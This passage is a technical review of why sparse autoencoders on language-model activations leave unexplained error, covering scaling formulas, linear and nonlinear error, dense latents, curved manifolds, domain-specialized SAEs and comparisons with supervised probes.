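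## Is the unexplained part of the activations made of rare features?

Every SAE leaves part of the activations unexplained. If this error consisted mainly of rare features, wider dictionaries should gradually remove it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that some of the error hardly shrinks as the dictionary widens, which led other researchers to study the error itself.

### The error that width does not remove

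For SAEs on GPT-4 with 32 active latents per token, the formula fitted by the OpenAI researchers comes to

FVU ≈ 1.49 × N^(−0.163) + 0.20

Here N is the number of latents, and the second term is the constant that adding latents does not reduce. This constant is still about 0.18 with 128 active latents. The table gives values for 32 active latents. Its last two rows are extrapolations, because the fit did not include the 16-million-latent SAE.

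| Latents | Part that shrinks | Constant | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The researchers had not expected a constant error term. An SAE with unlimited latents could have one for every direction an activation might take, and could then reconstruct any activation with a single active latent. So this term can't stay constant at every width. It probably represents error that falls too slowly to notice over the widths they trained.

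Random noise behaves this way. When the researchers trained SAEs with N latents on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise, the error fell only as N^(−0.04), compared with about N^(−0.26) for activations of similar size from GPT-2 small. At the slower rate, halving the error takes about 34 million times as many latents. The researchers suggest that activations contain a spectrum of components, from highly structured ones that SAEs learn quickly to some that may be pure noise.

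Rare features whose frequencies follow Zipf's law would produce a different curve. In the earlier example with 1.3 billion features, each tenfold increase in the number of resolved features would lower the FVU by the same 11 percentage points until all of them were resolved. In the GPT-4 formula, the first tenfold increase from 131,072 latents lowers the FVU by 7 points and the next by only 5. A steeper frequency law would make the error fall toward zero, with no constant. Rare features could produce an apparent constant only if a separate group of them together carried a lot of variance but were each too rare for any of these SAEs to resolve.

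### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues looked for patterns in the error of 329 SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope (for Gemma 2 2B and 9B) and Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B). They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded roughly the first 200 tokens of each, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations per SAE. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these activations and used the other 97,000 for testing.

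The first regression predicts the squared length of the error on each token from the activation. For most SAEs, its R² (the share of variance it predicts) was between 0.70 and 0.95, but lower in the first and last few layers. In Gemma 2 9B, simpler predictors (the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length and the model's prediction loss) did much worse, except that token identity did better in the first few layers.

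Missing features could explain why this works. Suppose an SAE lacks two features with perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, and these features always have strengths 2 and 3 when present. The squared error is 4 when only the first is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. In each case, the dot product of the activation with 2d₁ + 3d₂ equals the squared error, as long as the other features are perpendicular to both.

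The second regression predicts the whole error vector by multiplying the activation by a matrix. Its R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for wider SAEs and for SAEs with more active latents. The predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activation. If an SAE only underestimated every strength, the two would point in the same direction, so shrinkage was not the main reason the regression could predict the error. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large subspaces.

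For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the third regression predicts a wider SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a narrower SAE's squared error on the same token by a single number. This worked well, though less well when the widths were further apart. Wide SAEs therefore tend to fail on the same tokens as narrow ones.

If widening the dictionary mainly resolved rare features, we might expect the error to drop sharply on a few tokens and stay the same elsewhere. The regression is evidence that such drops account for little of the overall variation. But features too rare for even the widest SAE to learn would not cause any drops, so many features could still be missing.

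### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues use "linear error" for the part of the error that the matrix predicts and "nonlinear error" for the rest. For example, suppose an activation is 2d₁ + 3d₂, with d₁ and d₂ at right angles, and the SAE has a latent only for d₁, so the error is 3d₂. A matrix that keeps only the part of the activation along d₂ predicts this error exactly, so the error is linear.

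The SAE could instead have a latent for d₂ that is zero when the feature's strength is below 1 and exactly right otherwise. The error is then 0.8d₂ at strength 0.8 and zero at strength 1.2. No matrix can compute this error from the input, because a matrix that maps 0.8d₂ to itself also maps 1.2d₂ to itself, not to zero. So at least part of the error is nonlinear, even though the SAE isn't missing any features.

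Nonlinear error is the fraction of variance still unexplained after adding the predicted linear error to the reconstruction. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary widened with the number of active latents held fixed, while linear error fell. In four other layers, nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width, but there were too few SAEs to be sure of the trend.

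From the results for layer 20, they divide the total error into three parts.

| Part of the error | How they estimate it | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Total error minus the constant in the scaling formula | A curve fitted to SAEs of several widths |
| Remaining linear error | The constant minus the nonlinear error | The same curve, and nonlinear error staying flat at greater widths |
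| Nonlinear error | What remains after the linear prediction | Direct measurement, at the widths tested |

The total error and its linear and nonlinear parts are measured, but the split of the linear part into absent features and a permanent remainder is extrapolated, because it depends on the error that an extremely wide SAE would have.

The "absent features" part also includes only the unexplained variance that the fitted curve predicts wider SAEs would remove. Features too rare for any of the trained SAEs to learn would be part of the constant instead, so the "absent features" part could underestimate the variance due to missing features. It could also overestimate it, because some of the improvement in wider SAEs doesn't come from newly resolved features.

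### Can missing features look nonlinear?

A matrix can isolate missing features exactly only if no other features use the same dimensions, which is impossible when billions of features share a few thousand dimensions.

Suppose that missing features account for a share r of the variance, and that missing and resolved features are independent and spread evenly over the same dimensions. The best linear prediction of the missing part is then r times the mean-centered activation. This prediction has an R² of r, which leaves a nonlinear FVU of r(1 − r). If r is 0.2, the nonlinear FVU is 0.16, so four fifths of the error caused by missing features counts as nonlinear.

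Engels and colleagues produced this pattern in an experiment with artificial activations. They built the activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and removed some of the directions to imitate missing features. Although there was no other source of error, apparent nonlinear error rose and then fell as they removed more features, following the same shape as the formula r(1 − r).

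In a more realistic version, they used reconstructions from a Gemma Scope SAE as activations, so the true directions were the SAE's own. They removed some latents, then added noise either to the activations, to imitate a component that isn't sparse, or to the new reconstructions, to imitate SAE errors. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts of noise at 0.98 for the first kind and 0.90 for the second, so the method worked as intended here. But the directions came from a dictionary with about 16,000 latents, and features that SAEs have never resolved may be arranged differently.

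In the two middle layers, nonlinear error stays flat as SAEs get wider, which is some evidence against the idea that missing features cause it. If the formula r(1 − r) applied and wider SAEs reduced r from 0.3 to 0.2, nonlinear error would fall from 0.21 to 0.16. It might still stay flat if even the widest SAE were far from learning any of the features responsible.

### How different are the two parts?

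Engels and colleagues first compared the linear and nonlinear parts of the error by repeating the test of predicting squared length from the activation. The prediction was almost perfect for the whole activation, good for linear error, and noticeably worse for nonlinear error. They infer that, compared with linear error, nonlinear error contains fewer features that an SAE has yet to learn.

They then trained new SAEs on each part separately. The errors came from an SAE with 16,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and their linear and nonlinear parts were about equal in size. After about 100 million tokens, the FVU was about 0.54 for the SAE trained on linear error and 0.59 for the one trained on nonlinear error. To test how interpretable the latents were, a language model wrote an explanation of each one and used it to predict where the latent fires. These predictions scored about 5 percentage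 points higher for the SAE trained on linear error.

These differences are fairly small. The second SAE still explained about 41% of the nonlinear error, so this error is not just noise. We also can't learn much about very rare features from these results, because a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably not appear at all in 100 million.

### Effects on the model's output

Even a large error could be irrelevant to what the model does, so Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear error. They then measured how much of the rise in prediction loss caused by using the reconstruction alone was undone. Each part undid roughly as much as expected from its size, and linear error perhaps slightly more. Nonlinear error therefore contains information that the model uses.

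Engels and colleagues recount that Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction raised the model's loss more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors "pathological". We would expect this effect if the errors consisted of features the model relies on.

But a random direction is a weak baseline, since much of the activation space may matter little to the model. Two later studies instead moved activations along the difference between two randomly chosen real activations. SAE errors did not have an unusually large effect compared with these changes. The errors seem to lie in directions along which real activations vary. Missing features would lie in such directions, but so would many other kinds of error.

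Whatever its source, the error makes the model's predictions substantially worse. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the widest SAE's reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss, relative to replacing them with zeros. But according to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the resulting loss was about the same as that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### Is the encoder at fault?

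An SAE may have the right directions but activate the wrong latents or give them the wrong strengths. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the decoder directions and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that picks latents step by step for each activation. Gradient pursuit used the same number of active latents as the original SAE.

Gradient pursuit reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left nonlinear error almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that it mainly corrected simple errors such as shrinkage. Encoder failure therefore seems to explain little of the nonlinear error, at least in the layer they tested. The test doesn't rule out encoder failure entirely, because gradient pursuit isn't guaranteed to find the best combination of latents. Gradient pursuit also can't correct wrong decoder directions.

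Their second attempt used SAEs on earlier parts of the network. In Gemma 2, the activation at layer 20 is the activation at layer 19 plus the outputs of the attention and MLP components. The reconstruction of each of these earlier parts predicted 4% to 14% of the variance in the nonlinear error at layer 20, and 6% to 10% of the variance in the total error. Layer 20's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is hard to interpret because the nonlinear error is by definition partly a function of that reconstruction.

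SAEs trained on earlier layers therefore capture some of what an SAE misses at a later layer. That part could include features that the earlier-layer SAEs resolved, but most of the error remained unexplained.

### Features that are active most of the time

SAEs can describe sparse features with few active latents, but a network may also need to represent information that is relevant on nearly every token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. These dense latents are common, and researchers had debated whether they reflect something in the network or are a side effect of SAE training.

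To find out where dense latents come from, Sun and colleagues took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and identified the subspace spanned by its dense latents. A new SAE trained on the activations with this subspace removed had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result held for SAEs with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents, and training for longer did not make dense latents go away. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the activations.

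Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Since a latent can't have a negative value, an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had earlier reported similar pairs in GPT-2 small and tentatively attributed them to a failure of training, with one latent cancelling the other's mistakes. Sun and colleagues instead interpret each pair as the two halves of a single line.

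They identified several kinds of dense latent in Gemma 2 2B:

- Position latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text.
- Some latents in early layers fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and mostly ignore words such as "the" and "in".
- In the last layer, 21 dense latents each raise or lower the probability of many tokens that start with the same letter.
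- Another group lies mostly in directions with little direct effect on which token comes next. Some of these latents affect how spread out the model's predictions are.
- One pair in each layer reconstructs most of the direction along which activations vary most.

Another kind of latent seems to change its meaning from one text to another. In a passage about a casino, one latent of a pair fired on facts about the casino and the other fired on the search for a buyer. In another passage, one of the same two latents fired on healthcare and the other on a press conference. When the researchers pushed activations toward one latent of such a pair, the model's continuation tended to shift toward whatever that latent had fired on in the same passage. A language model judge could usually tell which of the two topics a continuation matched when it saw examples from that passage, but it was undecided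 in 53% to 80% of cases when the examples came from other passages.

Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions work like registers, which hold whatever topic is currently active, although they can't rule out that the directions have fixed meanings that are hard to describe. If the directions are registers, a network could use one to track an obscure coffee shop through a passage without a separate direction for that shop. The network would still need some way to recall facts about the shop, so registers would not replace every rare feature.

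Dense features could cause a lot of error because they use up active latents. Suppose an SAE has 60 active latents per token and the activations contain 100 dense features at right angles to one another. The SAE can't represent all of them on any token, even if its dictionary contains all 100 directions. The resulting error would be largely linear, since a matrix can recover whatever lies in a fixed subspace. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest adding a small dense component alongside the sparse latents.

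In their study of dense latents, Sun and colleagues did not measure how much of the reconstruction error such features cause. They explained fewer than half of the latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Curved manifolds

Manifolds with many dimensions can also leave an error that shrinks slowly as latents are added. If only one latent can be active for each point, using 100 times as many latents reduces the squared error on a circle by a factor of about 10,000. On a sphere with a 16-dimensional surface, the same increase reduces the error by less than half.

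*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the shape of activations predicts how an SAE's error changes with its width. It used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it estimated the intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which activations vary locally) and the curvature (how far nearby activations depart from a flat surface).

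As width increased, error fell more slowly in layers with greater curvature. In the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93% of the differences between layers in this rate. The pattern could have arisen because curvature and the rate both change with depth, so the researchers also predicted the rate for held-out blocks of layers. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together gave an R² of 0.83 for one model and 0.96 for the other, better than the formulas based only on depth.

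Only six layers had SAEs of enough different widths to estimate a constant. Within each model, the constant was higher in layers with greater curvature and intrinsic dimension. This is weak evidence, since it compares only three layers in each model.

Curvature and dimension are hard to separate in a real network, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial manifolds in which the two varied independently. The SAEs had between 256 and 4,096 latents, with 32 active at a time. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell, while curvature explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error left at the greatest width, and dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly.

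These manifolds contained no rare features, so the error can shrink slowly even when rare features are absent. The Gemma results are less conclusive, because activations made from very many sparse features might also have high measured dimension and curvature, and because the SAEs of different widths were trained for different amounts. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the constant would persist at unlimited width.

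Michaud and colleagues are concerned that tiling may also take many latents away from rare features. If it does, manifolds would be the reason rare features are missing, but most of the remaining error could still come from the manifolds themselves.

### Structure that isn't linear at all

Some of the error might come from information that the network doesn't store as a sum of directions. Engels and colleagues cite a study that found "onion-like" features, which do not lie in any linear subspace, in small recurrent networks trained on artificial tasks. If language models have similar features, ordinary SAEs could not represent them efficiently at any realistic width. But the near-perfect prediction of an activation's squared length is modest evidence that most of the activation is a sum of directions.

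The five explanations make overlapping predictions.

| Possible source of error | Could a matrix predict it from the activation? | Does it shrink in wider SAEs? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rare features | Fully if they have their own dimensions, otherwise partly | Only once the SAE is wide enough to resolve them |
| Dense features | Mostly, if they lie in a fixed subspace | Slowly, if too few latents can be active |
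| Curved manifolds | Only a small part | Slowly if they have many dimensions |
| Encoder mistakes | Shrinkage yes, most others no | Not necessarily |
| Nonlinear structure | Partly at best | Slowly, if at all |

Linear error that remains in wide SAEs could come from dense features or from features too rare to resolve. The remaining nonlinear error could come from manifolds, encoder mistakes, nonlinear structure, or rare features that share dimensions with resolved ones. The evidence for dense features and manifolds is more direct, because researchers have found both in real activations. Nobody has measured how much of the remaining error comes from rare features.

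### How many rare features could the error contain?

Each very rare feature adds so little to the average error that these features can account for much of it only if there are an enormous number of them.

Suppose that about 100 features are active on each token, all equally strong and nearly at right angles. If a network has 1.3 billion missing features that each occur once in a billion tokens, an average of 1.3 of them are active on each token, and they account for about 1.3% of the activations' squared length. To account for a constant of 0.20, about 20 such features would have to be active on every token, even in ordinary text, and the network would need 20 billion of them.

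This makes it doubtful that features as rare as those in Olah's argument cause most of the error. But it isn't evidence that there are few such features, because even 1.3 billion of them would change the error by much less than the uncertainty about how much other sources contribute.

A rare feature missing from the dictionary might be hard to notice even on a token where it is present. With an FVU of 0.30, one missing feature out of 100 would raise the error on that token from about 30% of the activation's squared length to about 31%. Some features have a larger effect, such as "make sure" in GPT-2, but researchers knew which texts to compare for that one because a wider SAE already had the latent. They need another way to find the relevant text for features that no SAE has resolved.

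## Can rare features be found by training on text where they are common?

A feature that almost never occurs in general text may be fairly common in text on one subject. Researchers can therefore train an SAE only on text about that subject, or give such text extra weight, instead of building a dictionary for everything the model represents.

### Raising a feature's frequency

Suppose a model has a feature for one unusual chemical reaction, active on one token in a billion. If the feature is active only in text about one branch of chemistry, and that text makes up one token in 100,000, then the feature is active on one token in 10,000 within that text.

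| | General text | Text from the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the feature | One in a billion | One in 10,000 |
| Expected occurrences in ten million tokens | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Living latents needed | About a billion | About 10,000 |

The last row assumes that the frequency threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet, about one divided by the number of living latents, also holds for SAEs trained on a single domain.

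If a domain makes up a share s of all text, training only on that domain can raise a feature's frequency by a factor of at most 1/s, so broad domains help less. For example, if medicine made up 1% of all text, training on medicine alone could raise a feature's frequency from one token in a billion to one in ten million, which is still very rare.

Selecting text also doesn't create new examples. To collect ten million tokens about the branch of chemistry, researchers would have to search about a trillion tokens of general text, though searching can take much less compute than running the language model on every token. Common features from unrelated subjects would also no longer take up latents that the rare feature could use.

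### Specialized SAEs

Muhamed and colleagues start from a small seed sample of text about the subject. They search a large collection for related text and then continue training an existing general SAE on what they find. They call the result a specialized SAE.

Their main experiment used Gemma 2B, a first-generation Gemma model, and a general SAE with 16,384 latents. The seed was 9,200 tokens from physics papers. They used it to retrieve 13.9 million tokens, about 1,500 times as many, from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

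They compared several ways of retrieving text:

- BM25 looks for passages that share words with the seed and gives uncommon words more weight.
- Dense retrieval uses a separate neural network to turn passages into vectors, and picks those with the highest cosine similarity to the seed.
- TracIn reranks passages that one of the other methods has already selected. It computes how the SAE's parameters would change in a training step on a candidate passage and in a step on the seed. If the two changes point in similar directions, training on the candidate should also reduce the SAE's loss on the seed.

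They compared the resulting SAEs at similar numbers of active latents, measuring how well the model predicted text when using each SAE's reconstructions. On physics papers, both versions of TracIn did slightly better than dense retrieval alone, which did better than BM25. All four methods beat further training on all of OpenWebText. The results were similar for toxic text, where the seed was about 4,000 tokens.

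Muhamed and colleagues also tested the physics SAEs on a set of instructions and answers about physics. BM25 did much worse there, as did an SAE trained repeatedly on the seed, although that SAE had done well on papers. They suggest that the repeated training made it fit the format of the papers. Dense retrieval did well on both kinds of text. TracIn adds only a little, so it may not be worth the extra computation.

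### Do rare words gain latents?

Better predictions on physics text could come from common physics features alone, so Muhamed and colleagues also looked at rare tokens. For each latent, they found the ten tokens whose probability its direction raises most. They then grouped the tokens in their physics test data by frequency and measured what share of each group appeared in at least one latent's top ten.

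The SAE trained on retrieved text covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than the one trained on all of OpenWebText. Many of the newly covered tokens were physics terms. This is some evidence that training on specialized text helps an SAE learn rarer features, but the test is indirect, because a latent that makes a word more likely to come next does not necessarily respond to the concept the word names. The test also does not measure whether any latent fires reliably when a rare concept is present.

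### Giving more weight to badly reconstructed examples

Some features are rare even within physics, and ordinary training on physics text still favors the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried a tilted loss, which gives more weight to examples that the SAE reconstructs badly:

L(t) = (1/t) × ln((e^(tL₁) + e^(tL₂) + … + e^(tLₙ)) / n)

Here L₁ to Lₙ are the ordinary SAE losses on n examples, and t is the tilt. When t is close to zero, L(t) is close to the average loss. As t grows, L(t) approaches the largest loss. In a training step, example i is weighted by e^(tLᵢ) divided by the sum of these terms for all examples. The table shows this for three examples with losses of 1, 2 and 6.

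| Tilt | Tilted loss | Weight of loss 1 | Weight of loss 2 | Weight of loss 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 3.00 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 3.24 | 27% | 29% | 44% |
| 1 | 4.93 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 97.6% |
| 10 | 5.89 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |

Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and one billion, so the worst example in each batch almost completely determined each training step.

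They first tried the tilted loss on a language model with only a million parameters, using an SAE with 64 latents. It reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. In the physics SAEs, tilting moved coverage further toward rare tokens. But they scaled each SAE's coverage to the same total, so this doesn't show that the tilted SAEs covered more rare tokens in absolute terms.

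Latents trained with the tilted loss fired on more text, and a language model's explanations of them better predicted where they would fire. Muhamed and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the latents miss fewer instances of a rare concept but are each less specific. This makes the latents better suited to detecting concepts than to precisely changing the model's behavior.

A large loss doesn't always mean that a rare feature is missing. If an activation contains noise or part of a curved manifold, the SAE may reconstruct it badly every time, and a high tilt would keep directing training at it. The method kept the model's predictions comparable to those with ordinary training only within a limited range of L0, about 85 to 100 for physics.

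### Removing gender from a classifier

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether specialized SAEs are useful for editing a model. They used a classifier that predicts whether a short biography describes a professor or a nurse, based on the activations of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. The biographies came from a dataset called Bias in Bios. In the classifier's training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by detecting gender. On balanced test data, its accuracy was only 24.4% for the group on which it did worst.

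The SHIFT method finds the latents the classifier relies on and switches off those that represent the unwanted property. The general SAEs had 32,768 latents each and covered every layer of the model. To specialize them, the researchers retrieved eight million tokens using only five biographies as the seed. The table gives the accuracy for the worst group.

| Method | Without retraining the classifier | After retraining |
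|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | – |
| Switching off neurons instead of latents | 41.5% | – |
| Concept vectors for 20 keywords | 67.7% | – |
| SHIFT with general SAEs | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| SHIFT with specialized SAEs | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 91.9% | – |

Specialization raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. When the researchers retrained the classifier after switching off the latents, the advantage shrank to 0.5 points.

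Gender is not a rare property of biographies, so this result mainly reflects how well the dictionary suits the domain. The researchers tested missing features more directly by keeping only 4,096 latents from each general SAE, which reduced worst-group accuracy to 48.6%. Training these small SAEs on the domain raised it to 78.8%, restoring much of what the dictionaries had lost.

In both cases, the researchers used balanced data with gender labels to choose which latents to switch off. Someone with those labels could simply train a better classifier. The task may also be easier than it seems. Marks, one of the developers of SHIFT, noted in a 2025 online discussion that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. He said this made him less confident that SHIFT would succeed on more complicated tasks.

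### Training a second SAE on the errors

Continuing to train a general SAE on one domain can damage the latents it already has. SAE Boost, introduced in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025), avoids this by leaving the general SAE unchanged. It trains a small second SAE on text from the domain to predict the general SAE's reconstruction error, x − x̂, and then adds the second SAE's output to x̂.

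The second SAE had 1,024 latents, about five of them active per token. It had no constant vector, so it contributed nothing when none of its latents fired. For two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained one such SAE for each of three domains, on a billion tokens each.

| Domain | Variance explained, Qwen | Variance explained, Llama | Prediction loss with reconstruction, Qwen |
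|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57% → 72% | 55% → 70% | 0.94 → 0.77 |
| Russian | 46% → 73% | 66% → 71% | 4.72 → 2.06 |
| United Nations debates | 69% → 77% | 67% → 76% | 2.46 → 2.28 |

Adding any of these second SAEs changed the explained variance on general text by less than 1%. By contrast, fine-tuning the whole Qwen SAE on United Nations debates reduced the explained variance on general text from 72% to 52%, although the fine-tuned SAE explained 85% of the variance on debates.

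But training on the errors is probably not essential. The researchers added 1,024 latents to the original SAE and trained only those on text from the domain, to reconstruct the model's activations rather than the SAE's errors. The extended SAE explained about as much variance as SAE Boost on the debates and slightly more on chemistry and Russian, but used more active latents per token. Most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the old latents fixed while training new ones on text from the domain.

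The new latents often represented subjects that the general SAE covered poorly. For instance, one responded to hydrogen chemistry, while the general latent with the most similar direction responded to personal relationships. But another new latent, for energy values in chemistry, was closest to a general latent for terms about chemical reactions, so it may refine something the general SAE already had.

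The large gain on Russian for Qwen probably reflects a gap in the training data of its general SAE, which was trained on English educational web pages. Russian is a large part of the internet, so the Russian results may have little to do with rarity. The SAE for Llama, which another team trained, started out much better on Russian and gained much less.

SAE Boost also needs a lot of text. When the second SAE was trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, it could reduce the explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and this interference became small only after about 200 million tokens. In the chemistry example, where the domain makes up one token in 100,000, collecting 200 million tokens would mean searching 20 trillion. The method is therefore better suited to a language or a whole scientific field than to a very narrow topic.

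### Adding text about one topic

Researchers can also oversample a topic by mixing extra text on it into the training data of a general SAE. If the narrow branch of chemistry made up 1% of the training mix, the feature that occurs once in 10,000 of its tokens would occur once in a million tokens of the mix, a thousand times its original frequency. The other 99% of the text would still maintain the general latents.

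In a short note in its September 2024 update, Anthropic described looking for latents specific to biological weapons. Even its 34-million-latent SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet had few, and the most relevant latents responded to material on making dangerous or illegal things in general. The team then had a model write text about biological weapons and added it to the training mix. In the resulting SAE, the most useful latents for recognizing harmful prompts responded to more specific subjects, including modifying pathogens.

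Generated text removes the need to search trillions of tokens for examples. But latents may respond to the style of the generated text, and the note includes no measurements that would rule this out. The team calls the result encouraging, and adds that covering all features in a layer might take more computation than companies now use to train language models.

### A dictionary for medicine

Some researchers train an SAE on a single domain from the start. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They compared these SAEs with the general ones from Gemma Scope.

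On medical text, the medical SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance at every level of sparsity. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis, femur fractures and the hair cells of the inner ear. The example latents from Gemma Scope that were active on medical text were much more general, such as ones for "often", the articles "a" and "an", and forms of the verb "get".

O'Neill and colleagues also repeated the regressions that Engels and colleagues had used to study reconstruction error. The medical SAEs had less error than the general SAEs, and a linear function of the activation could predict a smaller share of it. We would expect both results if the general SAEs lacked many medical features that the medical SAEs had learned.

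They also conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. The evidence doesn't support this, because explained variance and linear error are averages that very rare features hardly affect. Medicine, like language as a whole, probably has its own common and rare features. A disease mentioned once in ten million tokens of medical text would appear only about five times in the training data.

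### Features of the model or patterns in the text?

An SAE learns from activations, which depend on the text. If the training text is repetitive, a latent may represent a pattern in that text even if the network has no corresponding feature. About 94% of the medical examples came from a single collection of entrance exam questions. O'Neill and colleagues put all their examples in a uniform format so that the SAEs would need fewer latents for the structure of the text, but this also made the training data less varied than medical writing in general.

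Narrow text also makes some features harder to separate. In chemistry text, a general chemistry feature may be active at nearly the same strength on every token, so the SAE can include it in the constant vector c instead of giving it a latent. If two features nearly always occur together within the domain, the sparsity penalty favors a single latent for both, even if they often occur separately in other text. A specialized SAE could have a very accurate latent for "hydrogen in a chemistry paper" that matches neither the network's hydrogen feature nor its chemistry feature.

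One way to check an SAE is to apply it to different text about the same subject. The physics SAE trained repeatedly on its seed did badly on this kind of test. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies a stricter version to SAEs trained on text embeddings for medical search. It takes SAEs and written explanations of their latents from one medical collection and tests them on five others.

Even a latent that works well on other text could represent a combination of features. Researchers also need to test whether the model uses it, for example by changing its value and observing the output. In the Bias in Bios experiment, switching off latents changed the classifier's decisions in the expected way, so at least some of them represented information that the classifier used. Better predictions with SAE Boost also indicate that its new latents carry information the language model uses, but they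 don't show that each latent matches one feature.

### Supervised probes

Researchers who already know which concept they want to detect can train a probe on labeled activations instead. A linear probe computes w · x + b from an activation x and predicts that the concept is present if the result is positive.

A probe largely avoids the problem of low frequency. Even if a coffee shop comes up only once in a billion tokens of ordinary text, a researcher could write a hundred sentences about it and a hundred similar sentences about other shops, then train a probe to tell them apart. However, a successful probe shows only that the activations contain information that distinguishes the shop from the others, not that the network has a separate feature for it.

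An SAE might still have an advantage over an ordinary probe when labels are scarce. If the SAE already has a latent for the concept, a few examples could be enough to identify that latent, whereas the probe has to estimate thousands of numbers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a tweet expresses happiness.

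Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. The alternatives were five standard methods applied directly to the activations. For each task, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the two choices on separate test data. This avoids crediting SAE probes for results that look good only because the researchers tried many of them.

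Including SAE probes gave no average improvement at any training set size from 2 to 1,024 examples. It also didn't help when positive examples made up as little as 5% of the data. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some labels, SAE probes did no better on average than ordinary probes. SAE probes often did worse on data that differed from the training data, such as text in another language.

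In another comparison, summarized by Peng and colleagues, Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods, including an ordinary probe and asking a language model directly, did better than an SAE. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE loses some information when it compresses an activation, which leaves less in its latents for detecting concepts.

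Both comparisons used general SAEs, so a specialized one might have done better. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this for harmful requests to a chat model in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). They continued training Gemma Scope SAEs on conversations, and the best single latent then detected harmful requests considerably better than before. But it still did worse than an ordinary linear probe, which was almost perfect even on new kinds of requests and new attempts to disguise them.

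Combining five or more latents nearly closed the gap on familiar data, but a larger gap remained on the new requests. The researchers also added varying amounts of the probes' training prompts to the SAEs' training data. This is close to oversampling the concept itself, but it made no significant difference.

It isn't clear why the SAEs did worse. The team thinks the model may have no single feature for harmful intent, and the probe may combine many features. In that case, the SAE could have found the right features and still done worse than the probe. Marks argues that even a perfect dictionary might not give better classifiers than ordinary probes, so these experiments are a poor test of whether SAEs find features. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests the SAEs did not find the right concepts.

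The comparisons suggest that when researchers can name a rare concept and produce examples of it, a probe takes less compute to train than a specialized SAE and usually detects the concept at least as well.

### Knowing where to look

A specialized SAE can be more useful when researchers know the domain but not the features within it. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are weaker for acting on known concepts and stronger for discovering unknown ones. For example, researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of news headlines and looked for latents that predicted how many readers clicked. They did not have to list possible reasons for clicking in advance. Unreliable latents are less of a problem in this setting because researchers can check each suggested concept by labeling headlines for it directly.

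Somebody still has to choose the domain, so none of these methods would direct researchers to a feature in a subject they had no reason to examine. The Anthropic team found more specific latents on biological weapons because it had already decided to look for them. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that an unrepresentative seed can produce an SAE that misses relevant concepts.

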